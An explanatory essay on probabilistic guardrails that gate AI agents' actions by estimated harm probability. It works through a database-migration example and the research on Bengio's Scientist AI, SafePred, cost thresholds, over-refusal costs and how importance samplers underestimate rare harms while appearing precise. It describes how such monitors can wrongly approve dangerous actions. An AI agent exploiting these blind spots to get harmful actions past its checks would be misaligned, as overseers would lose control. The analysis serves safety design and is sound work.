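# When an AI guardrail underestimates the probability of harm

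## How a guardrail approves an action from an estimated harm probability

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that can act as well as produce text, for example by running commands, editing files, sending messages or placing orders. A guardrail is a check that runs before such an action takes effect and can block it. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that most existing guardrails judge an action only by what is visible at that moment. Such a check can catch a click on a phishing link, but it will probably allow the deletion of logs that a later audit will need. A probabilistic guardrail instead estimates the probability that the proposed action will cause harm, and allows the action if the estimate is below a threshold.

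*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) argues that a guardrail should evaluate every action separately because nobody can test an agent in all the situations it will meet. It proposes rejecting any candidate action whose probability of harm is too high. If the simulations used to estimate that probability never reach the outcomes in which the harm occurs, the estimate will be near zero and the guardrail will approve a dangerous action.

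### From a proposed action to a decision

Suppose an agent maintains the database of an online shop. It has written a migration, a script that changes the structure of live data. This one copies all payments into a new table and deletes the old one. The agent asks to run the script tonight. The guardrail holds the command and takes as input the proposed action and the current state of the shop's systems.

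The next step uses a world model, which is any model that takes a state and an action and gives possible next states with their probabilities. It could be a test copy of the shop's servers or a language model that describes what would happen. When the world model is run many times on the migration, the script usually finishes in a few minutes, but occasionally something else happens.

The harm variable H is 1 if a simulated outcome counts as harm and 0 if it does not. People have to decide beforehand what counts. In the shop example, harm means the loss or corruption of any payment record. Whether an outcome is harmful can still be uncertain. In the framework of Bengio and colleagues, a language model might read a simulated outcome and assign a probability that it is harmful, "perhaps unreliably".

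A failure region is a set of outcomes that count as harm. The migration has two unrelated failure regions. The disk may fill up halfway through and leave some rows damaged. A nightly billing job may also write new payments to the old table after the script has copied it, and those payments are lost when the script deletes that table.

The guardrail uses the marked outcomes to estimate the probability of harm, then compares the estimate with the threshold, C. Whoever runs the system chooses C according to how much risk they will tolerate. In the shop example, C is 1 in 10,000. C applies to each action separately, so risk still accumulates over many actions. Bengio and colleagues calculate that 25 actions, each with a harm probability of 0.1, end in harm about 93% of the time.

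The migration runs if the estimate is below C. Otherwise the guardrail blocks it, and the designers need to have decided in advance what happens next. Chen and colleagues' system returns the predicted risks to the agent and asks for a safer proposal, up to a fixed number of attempts. Another option is a fallback policy, such as leaving the old table in place and alerting an engineer. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) has the guardrail abstain, and explicitly assumes that abstaining is the conservative choice. That assumption seems right for a migration that has not started, but it would be wrong for one that is half finished.

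### Two estimates inside one number

The single number that the guardrail compares with C combines two different estimates, and either can go wrong without the other.

One is the probability of harm within a theory. A theory is a candidate account of how the world works, complete enough to assign a probability of harm to each action. For the migration, there might be two theories about the billing job. Under the waiting theory, the job notices that the table is busy and waits, and under the writing theory, it keeps writing. All the figures for the shop are invented. A full disk has a probability of 1 in 100,000 under both theories. Lost payments are impossible under the waiting theory and have a probability of 99 in 100,000 under the writing theory. The total probability of harm is therefore 1 in 100,000 under the waiting theory and 100 in 100,000, or 1 in 1,000, under the writing theory.

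In practice nobody knows these figures in advance, and a sampler has to supply them. A sampler is a procedure that generates simulated outcomes or candidate theories from which to estimate a probability. The simplest sort draws n outcomes of the migration under one theory, counts those with H = 1 and divides by n:

P(H = 1 | action, theory) ≈ (number of harmful outcomes) / n

Estimating the probability by counting harmful simulations takes many simulations when the threshold is low. If the threshold is 1 in 10,000 and the guardrail simulates fewer than 10,000 migrations, a single harmful one puts the estimate above the threshold, so the guardrail could approve only if none were harmful.

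The other estimate combines the theories. Each theory starts with a prior, its probability before anyone looks at the data. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the theory's likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data if the theory were true, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. This gives each theory's posterior, its probability given the data.

Suppose the two theories start out equally likely, and the shop has logs from two earlier migrations in which the billing job wrote nothing. Under the waiting theory, both logs were certain to show no writes. Under the writing theory, the job falls inside the migration window half the time, so the probability that neither log shows a write is 1 in 4.

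| Theory | Prior | Likelihood of the two logs | Posterior | Harm probability of the migration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 1/2 | 1 | 4/5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Writing | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1 in 1,000 |

Averaging the harm probabilities, each weighted by its theory's posterior, gives the posterior predictive:

P(H = 1 | action, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(H = 1 | action, theory)

For the migration this is 4/5 × 0.00001 + 1/5 × 0.001 = 0.000208, or about 2 in 10,000. That is twice the threshold, so the guardrail refuses, even though the more probable theory makes the migration look very safe. The writing theory has only a 20% chance of being right, but it contributes nearly all of the risk.

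A guardrail can easily average the harm probability over two theories. A realistic agent faces far too many theories to list, so the guardrail has to sample theories as well as outcomes. Instead of averaging, it can search for the theory that gives the highest harm probability among those still plausible, and use that probability. Bengio and colleagues prove results about such worst-case theories, assuming the prior gives the true theory some weight.

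### Who proposes such guardrails, and what exists

The division of labour comes from work on "guaranteed safe AI" by Dalrymple and colleagues in 2024. As Bengio and colleagues summarise it, the approach has a world model, a safety specification that defines which states of the world are unacceptable, and a verifier, a computable procedure that checks an action or policy against the specification. In the shop, H serves as the specification and the comparison with C as the verifier. Engineers already had a related method, probabilistic shielding, which blocks actions on probabilistic criteria, but its basic form requires knowing the true model of the environment. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues use a posterior over theories instead.

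*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own. One part generates theories to explain data, and another answers questions by inference from those theories. One of the system's three intended uses is to estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause various harms, and to decide whether to allow the action. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads this work, founded the Montreal non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI.

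LawZero's 2026 paper gives the most detailed design so far. It centers on the Predictor, a model that takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a certain procedure would yield at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, then a 30% chance that releasing this answer would cause harm, and the system returns no prediction.

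Unlike C, the threshold in this design applies to the increase in the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) when the system releases an answer, compared with withholding it. This limit caps the factor by which an action multiplies the odds of harm, so a builder cannot convert it to an absolute limit like 1 in 10,000 without knowing the baseline risk. The Predictor can also average over a small set of explanatory statements that a separate component, the Explainer, samples for each query, which could introduce sampling errors. The paper's safety theorem addresses the danger that training yields a Predictor with hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues place harm from mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power outside its scope.

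Most of this remains theory. The 2024 paper includes one experiment, a game with ten actions, each described by ten yes-or-no features. A hidden string of ten bits determines how much reward each action tends to bring, and the game "explodes" if the reward on any turn exceeds a limit. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 games of up to 25 turns with several guardrails. The guardrail that used the posterior predictive had no explosions when C was small and frequent ones when C was larger. This is encouraging for the principle, but it reveals little about sampling errors, because ten bits allow only 1,024 theories and a computer can go through them all. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes the experiments as toy settings that permit exact Bayesian calculation, and lists the effect of approximation error as an open problem.

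The 2026 paper includes no experiments on a built system. It lists requirements for preparing the training data but gives no finished algorithm. Bengio and colleagues say they have not verified that current training methods would preserve the predictive range of ordinary language models.

LawZero intends to build a guardrail product. In July 2026 its immediate goal was a tool to attach to existing models, according to Patriquin (2026) in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. In September Canada and Germany announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars for the organisation, and LawZero's press release (2026) still described guardrails for today's models as something it expected Scientist AI to provide. An admiring article in November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, gives 2027 for the first demonstration of working products. The full Bayesian design would weigh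 theories by their posterior and use the resulting harm probability to gate a real agent's actions. No working prototype of it appears to have been made public by December 2026, though an unpublished one may exist.

Simpler predictive guardrails already exist. SafePred, built by Chen and colleagues for computer-using agents, asks a language model to describe an action's short-term and long-term effects and list the safety policies it would violate. A fixed rule converts the list into a severity score, and the guardrail allows the action if the score does not exceed a threshold. The developers report safety performance above 97.6% on two benchmarks. The procedure resembles the shop's, but the score is not a probability and is not derived from a posterior over theories. Such a system also could not easily simulate 10,000 futures for each action. *DreamGuard* (2026), a paper on a more efficient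 guardrail, notes that look-ahead by a language model can already require a lot of computation per action.

Independent results are mixed. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested the general pattern with a SafePred-style predictor on four language models, in office workflows and simulated household tasks. Forcing every action through a predictive check raised one model's safety score in the workflows from 72.5 to 78.3 out of 100 but lowered its task completion from 89.8 to 85.2. Across the four models, runs with the check used about six times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as runs without prediction.

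Their separate test of the forecasts, on seven models, bears more directly on false approvals. The models could miss many of the risky cases and still have high overall accuracy, because most recorded actions were harmless. They also predicted safety less accurately for events further ahead. These models gave verdicts without calibrated probabilities, so the test does not show how far a Bayesian guardrail would err. But it suggests that builders should not take a good average score as evidence that a guardrail catches rare harms.

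### The running example

If the writing theory is correct in the shop example, the true risk of the migration is 1 in 1,000, ten times the threshold of 1 in 10,000. An exact calculation gave 2 in 10,000, which is too low but still above the threshold, so the guardrail refuses the migration. If the guardrail instead used samplers and estimated the risk at 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the threshold and a hundredth of the true risk, the migration would run.

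Either estimate could have caused the error. The sampler of theories may have drawn only the waiting theory, under which 1 in 100,000 is correct. Or it may have drawn the writing theory too, but the sampler of outcomes never simulated a night when the billing job wrote to the old table during the migration, so the only harm it found was a full disk. In both cases the guardrail reports 1 in 100,000, which is accurate for the risk of a full disk. To tell the cases apart, an auditor needs a record of which theories the guardrail sampled and which outcomes it simulated under each.

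## What a wrong approval costs against a wrong refusal

The shop's threshold of 1 in 10,000 comes from comparing two amounts. Let B be the benefit of running the migration tonight, measured against whatever happens if the guardrail refuses. Let L be the loss if the migration damages payment records. Approving brings in B and loses L with probability p, so on average it is worth B − pL. Refusing is worth 0. The guardrail should therefore approve when pL is below B, which puts the threshold at

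C = B / L

If the shop's owner values the migration at 1 unit and the loss at 10,000 units, C is 1 in 10,000.

This rule is standard. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, assigns a cost to each kind of mistake and picks the prediction with the lowest expected cost. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient. Its threshold is c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN), where c_FP is the cost of treating a healthy patient and c_FN is the cost of leaving a sick one untreated. In a guardrail, blocking a harmless action costs B, and approving a harmful one costs L − B, because the shop still gets its new table. These costs add up to L, so the threshold is again B / L. *PRISM* (2026) derives a similar rule for AI assistants deciding whether to interrupt a user, weighing false alarms against staying silent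 when the user needed help.

### How much each mistake loses

With B = 1 and L = 10,000, the value of approving depends on the true risk as follows.

| True risk | Average value of approving | Right decision | Average cost of the wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | Approve | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | +0.9 | Approve | 0.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0 | Either | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −9 | Refuse | 9 |
| 1 in 100 | −99 | Refuse | 99 |
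| 1 (certain harm) | −9,999 | Refuse | 9,999 |

The cost of a wrong decision is L multiplied by the distance between p and C. In a false refusal, p is below C by at most C, so the cost is at most LC, which equals B. In a false approval, p can be above C by as much as 1 − C, so the cost can reach L − B.

In the running example, the guardrail estimates the risk at 1 in 100,000 and approves the migration, which appears to gain 0.9 on average but actually loses 9. The owner is unlikely to notice, because the migration goes well 999 times out of 1,000. One such approval loses as much on average as refusing ten migrations whose true risk is 1 in 100,000.

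A strict threshold does not help much if the estimate is too low. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives a small example from medical screening, where missing a sick patient is twice as bad as a false alarm. The right threshold is then 1/3 instead of the usual 1/2, and switching to it cuts the expected loss by 17.4%. But an overconfident model estimates 0.229 for a group of patients whose true probability is 0.40. That is below 1/3, so the model still misses those patients and the lower threshold doesn't reduce the loss. The shop has the same problem on a larger scale. Its owner would have to set C ten times lower before a reported risk of 1 in 100,000 led to a refusal.

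### Whether uncertainty alone justifies refusing

A guardrail that leans towards refusal whenever its estimate is very uncertain has a habit that Nichols and Zeckhauser criticized in American regulators in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986). The regulators based decisions about cancer risks on a "plausible upper bound". Suppose scientists give a 90% chance that a chemical's risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000. The regulators would have used 1 in 10,000, while Nichols and Zeckhauser would use the mean, about 2 in 100,000.

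If p is itself uncertain, the average value of approving is B − E[p]L, where E[p] is the mean of p over its possible values. The spread of p does not affect this value. A risk-neutral decision-maker, who cares only about the average outcome, would therefore make the same decision with a wide estimate as with a narrow one that has the same mean.

Deciding on the mean can be stricter than deciding on the median. Howard (1988) argues in *Uncertainty about Probability* that a single decision needs the mean of the uncertain probability, rather than the median, which others had suggested. In the shop, the median was the waiting theory's 1 in 100,000, which the guardrail would have approved. It refused only because it used the mean.

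An action that looks alarming can also have a mean risk below the threshold. Suppose another migration has a 95% chance of carrying no risk and a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. Its mean risk is 1 in 20,000, half the threshold, so the guardrail should approve it despite the 5% chance that the true risk is ten times the threshold. Nichols and Zeckhauser use these figures for a chemical B, which they compare with a chemical A whose risk is exactly 1 in 10,000. Many people would choose A to avoid the larger possible risk, and would double their chance of cancer by doing so.

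Uncertainty can be a good reason to look further before deciding. If an engineer could find out for certain whether the risk of that second migration is 0 or 1 in 1,000, the shop would run it if the risk was 0 and refuse it otherwise, for an average value of 0.95 units. Approving without the check is worth 0.5 units, so the check is worth up to 0.45. It would be worth nothing if everyone already knew that the risk was exactly 1 in 20,000. *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* makes the related point that describing the uncertainty about a probability does not improve a decision that has to rest on the information available now.

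When people can reverse a choice, uncertainty about it may be a reason to try it. *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2014) compares two treatments over two periods. One works half the time. The other has an unknown success rate, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so it also works half the time on average. A patient who starts with the unknown treatment and switches to the known one if it fails can expect about 1.08 healthy periods, against 1 with the known treatment throughout. This is an argument for having an AI agent try doubtful actions on a test copy, where a failure does little harm and people can learn from it.

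Builders who want more caution should raise L rather than inflate the probability estimate, because L is a single visible number that an auditor can dispute. Nichols and Zeckhauser show that if a risk is the product of five factors and an analyst doubles each one, the result is 32 times too high. Unequal inflation also puts risks in the wrong order. If action A is really twice as risky as action B, but the estimates exaggerate A by a factor of two and B by a factor of ten, B will look two and a half times as risky as A. If a guardrail using those estimates sent an agent back to find a safer proposal, the agent could return with the more dangerous one.

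### Irreversible loss, repetition and low estimates

Risk aversion matters for a guardrail, because refusing gives a certain 0 while approving is a gamble between a small gain and a large loss. Nichols and Zeckhauser say it is irrelevant to the choice between their two chemicals, because with either one the person gets cancer or does not. The guardrail's choice is closer to their example of fire insurance. Many homeowners would pay $200 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a $100,000 house, although the expected loss is only $100. They act as if the loss were $200,000. A shop owner with the same attitude should double L, which halves C to 1 in 20,000, and leave the estimate of p unchanged.

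L must also include the future value that an irreversible harm destroys. In the game that Bengio and colleagues used to test guardrails, an explosion ends the episode and the agent loses its remaining turns. Suppose each turn is worth 1, the current action has a 0.1 chance of ending the game, and only safe turns would follow. With 24 turns left, the action gains 1 but has an expected loss of 2.4, so the guardrail should refuse it. With five turns left, the expected loss is 0.5, so the guardrail should approve it. A fixed threshold C cannot give the right decision in both cases, because the probability of harm is the same.

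Repetition makes small risks large. If each use carries an independent risk p, the chance of at least one harm in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This formula gives the 93% for 25 actions at p = 0.1. Over a million uses, it gives about 0.63 for a risk of 1 in a million per use and more than 0.9999 for a risk of 1 in 100,000. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that with potentially more than a billion people running agents, a failure with a probability of one in a billion can happen many times. Their examples of a single catastrophic run include deleting a production database and making an irreversible payment.

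Wide use alone doesn't mean an agent needs a stricter threshold. If a million shops each run a migration with a true risk of 1 in 100,000, they gain a million units and lose about 100,000 to roughly ten harms. Some harm is nearly certain, but the group still has a large net gain because repetition multiplies the benefits too. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000, about 1,000 shops lose records and the group is 9 million units worse off. Based on the guardrail's estimate of 1 in 100,000, its builders would have expected a net gain of 900,000.

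The per-use threshold has to fall when a single harm would be unrecoverable for everyone. A company that will accept a 1% chance of such a loss over a million uses has to keep the risk to about 1 in 100 million per use.

The spread of p also matters when a decision is repeated, though not when it is made only once. *The Need for Second-order Probability Distributions Under Repeated Trials with Nonlinear Utilities* (Myers, 1993) simulates runs of 100 trials that score +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. If the chance of success is 0.5, the totals cluster around 0. If it is equally likely to be 0.75 or 0.25 and stays fixed throughout each run, the totals cluster around +50 and −50. The mean is 0 in both cases, but anyone who could not survive a total of −50 should treat them differently.

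The same thing happens when many agents share one mistaken assumption. Suppose 1,000 shops run the second migration above, with its mean risk of 1 in 20,000. If the risk is 1 in 20,000 at every shop, the chance that two or more lose records is about 0.12%. If the risk is either 0 at every shop or 1 in 1,000 at every shop, the chance is about 1.3%, roughly eleven times as high, though the expected number of harms is the same. The difference would matter to an insurer, or to a payment company that could repair one shop but not several.

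Shops that run the migration one after another can at least learn from the first failure. In Howard's example of a group of nuclear plants, one plant's failure can considerably raise the probability that an analyst must assign to a second failing. With the earlier posteriors of 4/5 and 1/5, a single harmful migration would raise the probability of the writing theory from 20% to 96%, and the risk of the next migration from 2 in 10,000 to nearly 1 in 1,000. If all the shops run the migration on the same night, they get this information too late to use it.

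The remaining reason for caution is that the reported estimate may not be the mean. A sampler that usually misses a rare failure region underestimates the true mean in most runs, even if it is right on average. The risk-neutral argument assumes a correctly centred estimate, so it does not support a guardrail that takes such a figure at face value.

### What refusing costs

A guardrail that refuses everything never approves a harmful action, but it is useless. Even a guardrail that wrongly refuses only a few actions can be worse than none. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 999 have a true risk of 1 in 100,000 and one has a true risk of 1 in 1,000. With no guardrail, the actions are worth a total of 890 units. A guardrail that blocks the dangerous action but also wrongly refuses 2% of the others reduces the total to 881. With these figures, the guardrail is better than none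 only if it wrongly refuses fewer than about 1% of the acceptable actions.

The result depends heavily on how bad the dangerous action is. If that one action were certain to cause harm, running without a guardrail would lose about 9,100 units, and even refusing everything would be better. Builders therefore need some idea of how bad an agent's worst proposals could be before they decide how many false refusals to accept.

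Refusing may also do harm directly, as with the half-finished migration. Leaving it there might carry a 1 in 100 risk of losing payments, while finishing it carries a risk of 1 in 1,000. The risk of finishing is ten times the threshold, but finishing is still clearly right. When refusal has a risk of its own, p₀, the guardrail should approve if p − p₀ is below B / L. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, goes further, arguing that the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against possible harms before they have proof, "offers no guidance at all". That seems too strong where waiting a day does almost no harm, but fair wherever both options are dangerous.

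Viscusi and Zeckhauser describe a similar imbalance at the US Food and Drug Administration, which they say worries far more about approving a harmful drug than about rejecting a useful one, partly to avoid blame. They would give equal weight to a death caused by a drug and a death caused by not having it. They mention a cancer treatment that killed 4% of patients but raised the chance of survival by an estimated 10 percentage points. The doctors were reluctant, but Zeckhauser and his wife, the patient, found the decision straightforward. Guardrail builders probably face the same pressure, because lost payments lead to an investigation and needless refusals usually do not.

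Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models similarly says that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'", although its drawbacks are sometimes worth accepting. A safeguard that interrupts too often can also become less effective. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve every file change and command. Some developers responded by bypassing the permission checks altogether, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this unsafe in most situations and also describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

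By August 2026, users were approving 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the commands were probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges, so this does not prove that users were careless. Anthropic also had a product reason to publish the figure, since the company was replacing the prompts with an automatic classifier. And the figure covers prompts that a person can approve, whereas a guardrail would block the action outright. Still, developers who switch off a prompt because it is tedious would probably also switch off a guardrail that stops their work for no good reason. The guardrail would then block no dangerous actions, so a builder who lowers C should also count the harm likely to result when operators disable it.

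## Why a missed failure region makes the risk estimate too low

The probability of harm is the sum of the probabilities of all harmful outcomes, and none of those can be negative. A sampler that misses some of these outcomes omits their probabilities from the sum, so its estimate tends to be too low. How often that happens depends on how the sampler draws outcomes.

From here on, we assume the writing theory is correct and the guardrail uses it, so any error comes from simulating outcomes. (A guardrail that never sampled the writing theory would have a similar gap in its sample of theories.) The migration's true risk of 0.001 is then the sum of 0.00001 for a full disk and 0.00099 for lost payments.

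### Plain sampling with too few draws

Plain sampling is the simple counting method, applied to N draws from the world model as it stands. Each draw is harmless with probability 1 − p, so

P(no harmful outcome in N draws) = (1 − p)ᴺ

If no draw is harmful, the estimate is zero and the guardrail approves, however strict its threshold. When each draw has probability p = 0.001 of being harmful, the chance that none is harmful is about 90% for 100 draws, 37% for 1,000 draws and 0.005% for 10,000 draws.

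Plain sampling is unbiased, so its estimates are right on average over many runs. With 100 draws, 10% of runs find a harmful outcome and give an estimate of 0.01 or more, at least ten times the true risk. These balance the other 90%, which give an estimate of zero. But the guardrail acts on a single run, so it approves the migration nine times out of ten.

In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) give the relative error of plain sampling as √((1 − p) / (pN)), where p is the true probability, N is the number of draws, and the relative error is the estimate's standard deviation divided by p. Reducing this error to 10% takes about 100,000 draws when p is 1 in 1,000, and about 100 billion when p is 1 in a billion, a risk they mention as possible in safety-critical systems.

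A zero from plain sampling is at least easy to distrust, because 100 harmless simulations clearly cannot establish a risk below 1 in 10,000. Plain sampling would also almost never produce the running example's estimate of 1 in 100,000. It needs about 100,000 draws to find one full disk, and those draws would include about 99 cases of lost payments. An estimate of 1 in 100,000 therefore probably came from a sampler that draws outcomes at different rates than they really occur.

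### A proposal that cannot reach part of the harm

Builders have a good reason to use such a sampler, since plain sampling wastes nearly all its draws on harmless outcomes. Importance sampling takes its draws from a proposal, a different distribution that makes harm more common, and corrects for this by weighting each draw. If p(x) is the true probability of outcome x and q(x) is its probability under the proposal, then

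estimate = (1/N) Σ w(x) H(x), with w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

To study full disks, for example, a builder could run half of the simulations on a disk that is about to fill up. Each full disk in the sample would then get a very small weight in the estimate, because the proposal produces full disks far more often than they occur in practice.

The weights work because q cancels. Outcome x turns up with probability q(x) and contributes p(x)/q(x) × H(x) when it does, so on average it contributes p(x)H(x), its correct share of the risk. The cancellation fails if q(x) is zero. The proposal never draws such an outcome, so the outcome contributes nothing:

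expected estimate = Σ p(x)H(x) over outcomes with q(x) > 0

The expected estimate is the total probability of the harmful outcomes that can be sampled from the proposal q(x). If q(x) is zero for some harmful outcomes that can happen, the expected estimate is too low by exactly their total probability. Corso and colleagues therefore require q(x) to be above zero for every harmful outcome that can happen.

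Suppose the shop's engineers left the billing job off the test copy so that a test could never charge a customer. No simulated night can lose payments, so the expected estimate is 0.00001. More simulations make the error harder to notice. If half the draws simulate a full disk, a million draws give an estimate of about 0.00001 with a relative standard error of 0.1%, but the true risk is still a hundred times higher.

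### A proposal that almost never reaches it

Any probability above zero satisfies the condition, however small. Suppose the engineers install the billing job, but the proposal still concentrates on full disks and produces lost payments only once in a million draws. The guardrail draws 10,000 outcomes and, for simplicity, every outcome in a region has the same weight.

| Outcome | True probability | Share of draws | Weight per draw | Expected number in 10,000 draws |
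|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disk | 0.00001 | 0.5 | 0.00002 | 5,000 |
| Lost payments | 0.00099 | 0.000001 | 990 | 0.01 |
| No harm | 0.999 | 0.499999 | about 2 | about 5,000 |

A run has a 99.0% chance of containing no lost payments ((1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). Such a run has about 5,000 full disks, each with a weight of 0.00002. These weights add up to 0.1, and dividing by 10,000 gives an estimate of 0.00001. The number of full disks varies by about 50 from run to run, so the relative error appears to be 1%, and the guardrail approves the migration.

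In nearly all of the remaining 1% of runs, lost payments are drawn once. That draw adds 990 / 10,000 = 0.099 to the estimate, so the guardrail reports a risk of about 0.1, roughly 99 times too high, and refuses the migration.

The estimator is still unbiased. The expected number of lost-payment draws is 0.01 and each adds 0.099, which comes to 0.00099. Adding 0.00001 for full disks gives the true risk of 0.001. But the estimator leads to the wrong decision 99 times out of 100, and each wrong decision loses 9 units on average.

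With the same 10,000 draws, plain sampling would have found about ten harmful outcomes, and the guardrail would have approved the migration in only about 1 run in 22,000. The next table gives the chance that a run contains no lost payments.

| Number of draws | Plain sampling | The proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 99.0% |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 90% |
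| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 37% |

A builder who plots the proposal's estimate against the number of draws will usually see a flat line at 0.00001 from about 1,000 to 100,000 draws, and may well conclude that the estimate has converged.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove a general result about how many draws are enough. It depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution stands in for another. Here the comparison is between the proposal and the true distribution of harmful outcomes, of which 1% are full disks and 99% are lost payments:

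0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.5) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.000001) ≈ 13.6

The required number of draws is roughly e to this power, or about 830,000. The theorem also shows that with only 10,000 draws, the estimate has at most a 13% chance of reaching even half of the true risk. The real chance in the shop is 1%, so the bound is loose, but it still shows that a sample this small will usually underestimate the risk.

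In the other 99% of runs, the guardrail accurately estimates only the probability of a full disk. In *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, Choi and Glynn (2025) find the same pattern in sums of many independent random quantities. When the sample is too small, importance sampling either returns zero or estimates the probability of only part of the event of interest. The estimate starts too low and rises to the correct value as the sample grows.

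### How proposals come to miss a region

The shop's figures are extreme, but the pattern is known from simulated safety tests of autonomous systems. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) analyses a standard normal random variable X. Failure means X ≥ γ or X ≤ −kγ, and the proposal is a normal distribution centred on γ. The paper proves that, unless the number of draws is enormous, the estimate is very likely to be close to the probability of X ≥ γ alone, while the measured error stays moderate enough to make the estimator look efficient.

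For example, if γ = 4 and k = 0.75, failure means a value above 4 or below −3. Values above 4 have a probability of about 0.00003, and values below −3 have a probability of about 0.00135. A proposal centred on 4 produces a value below −3 about once in 800 billion draws, so the risk estimate is about 44 times too low.

In a complicated system, an algorithm usually chooses the proposal, and it can miss a failure region. The cross-entropy method, a common choice, starts with an easier version of the failure, fits the proposal to the worst cases drawn so far, and gradually makes the failure harder. A region that yields few early draws can drop out. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) includes a two-dimensional example with three failure regions, in which the third is easy to overlook as failure gets rarer, and the estimate is then biased. The paper's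 remedy is a proposal with heavier tails, which spreads more draws over distant outcomes. *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2026) still reports degenerate behaviour from existing methods on several problems with more than one failure region.

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, measured the effect on a simulated pendulum that a controller tries to keep upright. The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, with a total probability of about 2 in 100,000. The cross-entropy proposal pushed it in only one direction, so it measured only about half of the risk. Over ten trials of 50,000 draws, its estimates were consistently too low, by 54% on average with a spread of 5 points. Plain sampling with the same number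 of draws gave estimates that were 39% too low on average, but with a spread of 99 points, because the expected number of falls was only about one per trial.

An underestimate by a factor of two would rarely change a guardrail's decision. The shop's error is larger because the proposal misses the region that accounts for 99% of the risk. If the two probabilities were swapped, so that the proposal concentrated on the more likely harm, the guardrail would estimate the risk at 0.00099 instead of the true 0.001 and correctly refuse.

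*Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for a standard class of problems, a proposal that covers only the most probable way of failing is enough to get close to the true probability with high confidence. This result is compatible with the one by Arief and colleagues. It helps only if the proposal covers the region that matters most, and a builder who has never found the other regions cannot know that it does. Bai and colleagues call the older, stricter criteria "safer" where it is feasible to find every region.

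Corso and colleagues describe defensive importance sampling, a partial protection that takes little extra computation and mixes plain draws into the proposal. If the shop takes 5,000 of its 10,000 draws from the unmodified world model and weights every draw by the mixture, no weight can exceed about 2. The chance of missing the lost payments falls from 99% to 0.7%, and a single draw that finds them adds 0.0002 to the risk estimate, which is enough for a refusal. The protection covers only harms that plain sampling could find anyway. If a region had a probability of 1 in 10,000, right at the threshold, 5,000 plain draws would still miss it about 61% of the time.

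### Why the run looks precise

The usual checks on an estimate's quality use only the draws that the sampler made, so they can't measure a region where it made none.

The relative error is computed from the variation among the weighted draws. A typical run has 5,000 full disks with identical weights, and the computed relative error is 1%. The estimator's true relative error is about 990%, nearly all of it due to a possible draw with a weight of 990 that the typical run does not include.

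Another common check is the effective sample size, which *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) defines as 1 / Σ w̄², where w̄ is each draw's weight divided by the sum of all the weights. It equals N if all the weights are the same and 1 if a single draw has all the weight. In the typical run it is about 5,000 out of 10,000, because the harmless draws have nearly equal weights and the full disks have almost none. Computed over the harmful draws alone, it is 5,000 out of 5,000. *A principled stopping rule for importance sampling* (2021) says that it is a reasonable way to judge the proposal but does not truly assess the quality of the estimate. Yang and colleagues, who use it to tune a proposal for language models, also warn that it can stay high while the proposal misses whole groups of failures.

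The runs that contain lost payments fail these checks, because one weight of 990 cuts the effective sample size from 5,000 to about 120 and raises the apparent relative error to about 100%. The checks therefore reject the runs that lead to a correct refusal and leave those that lead to a false approval. If the guardrail's software discards a rejected run and tries again, almost every estimate it keeps will be 0.00001, and the average over many runs, which was correct before runs were discarded, will be a hundred times too low.

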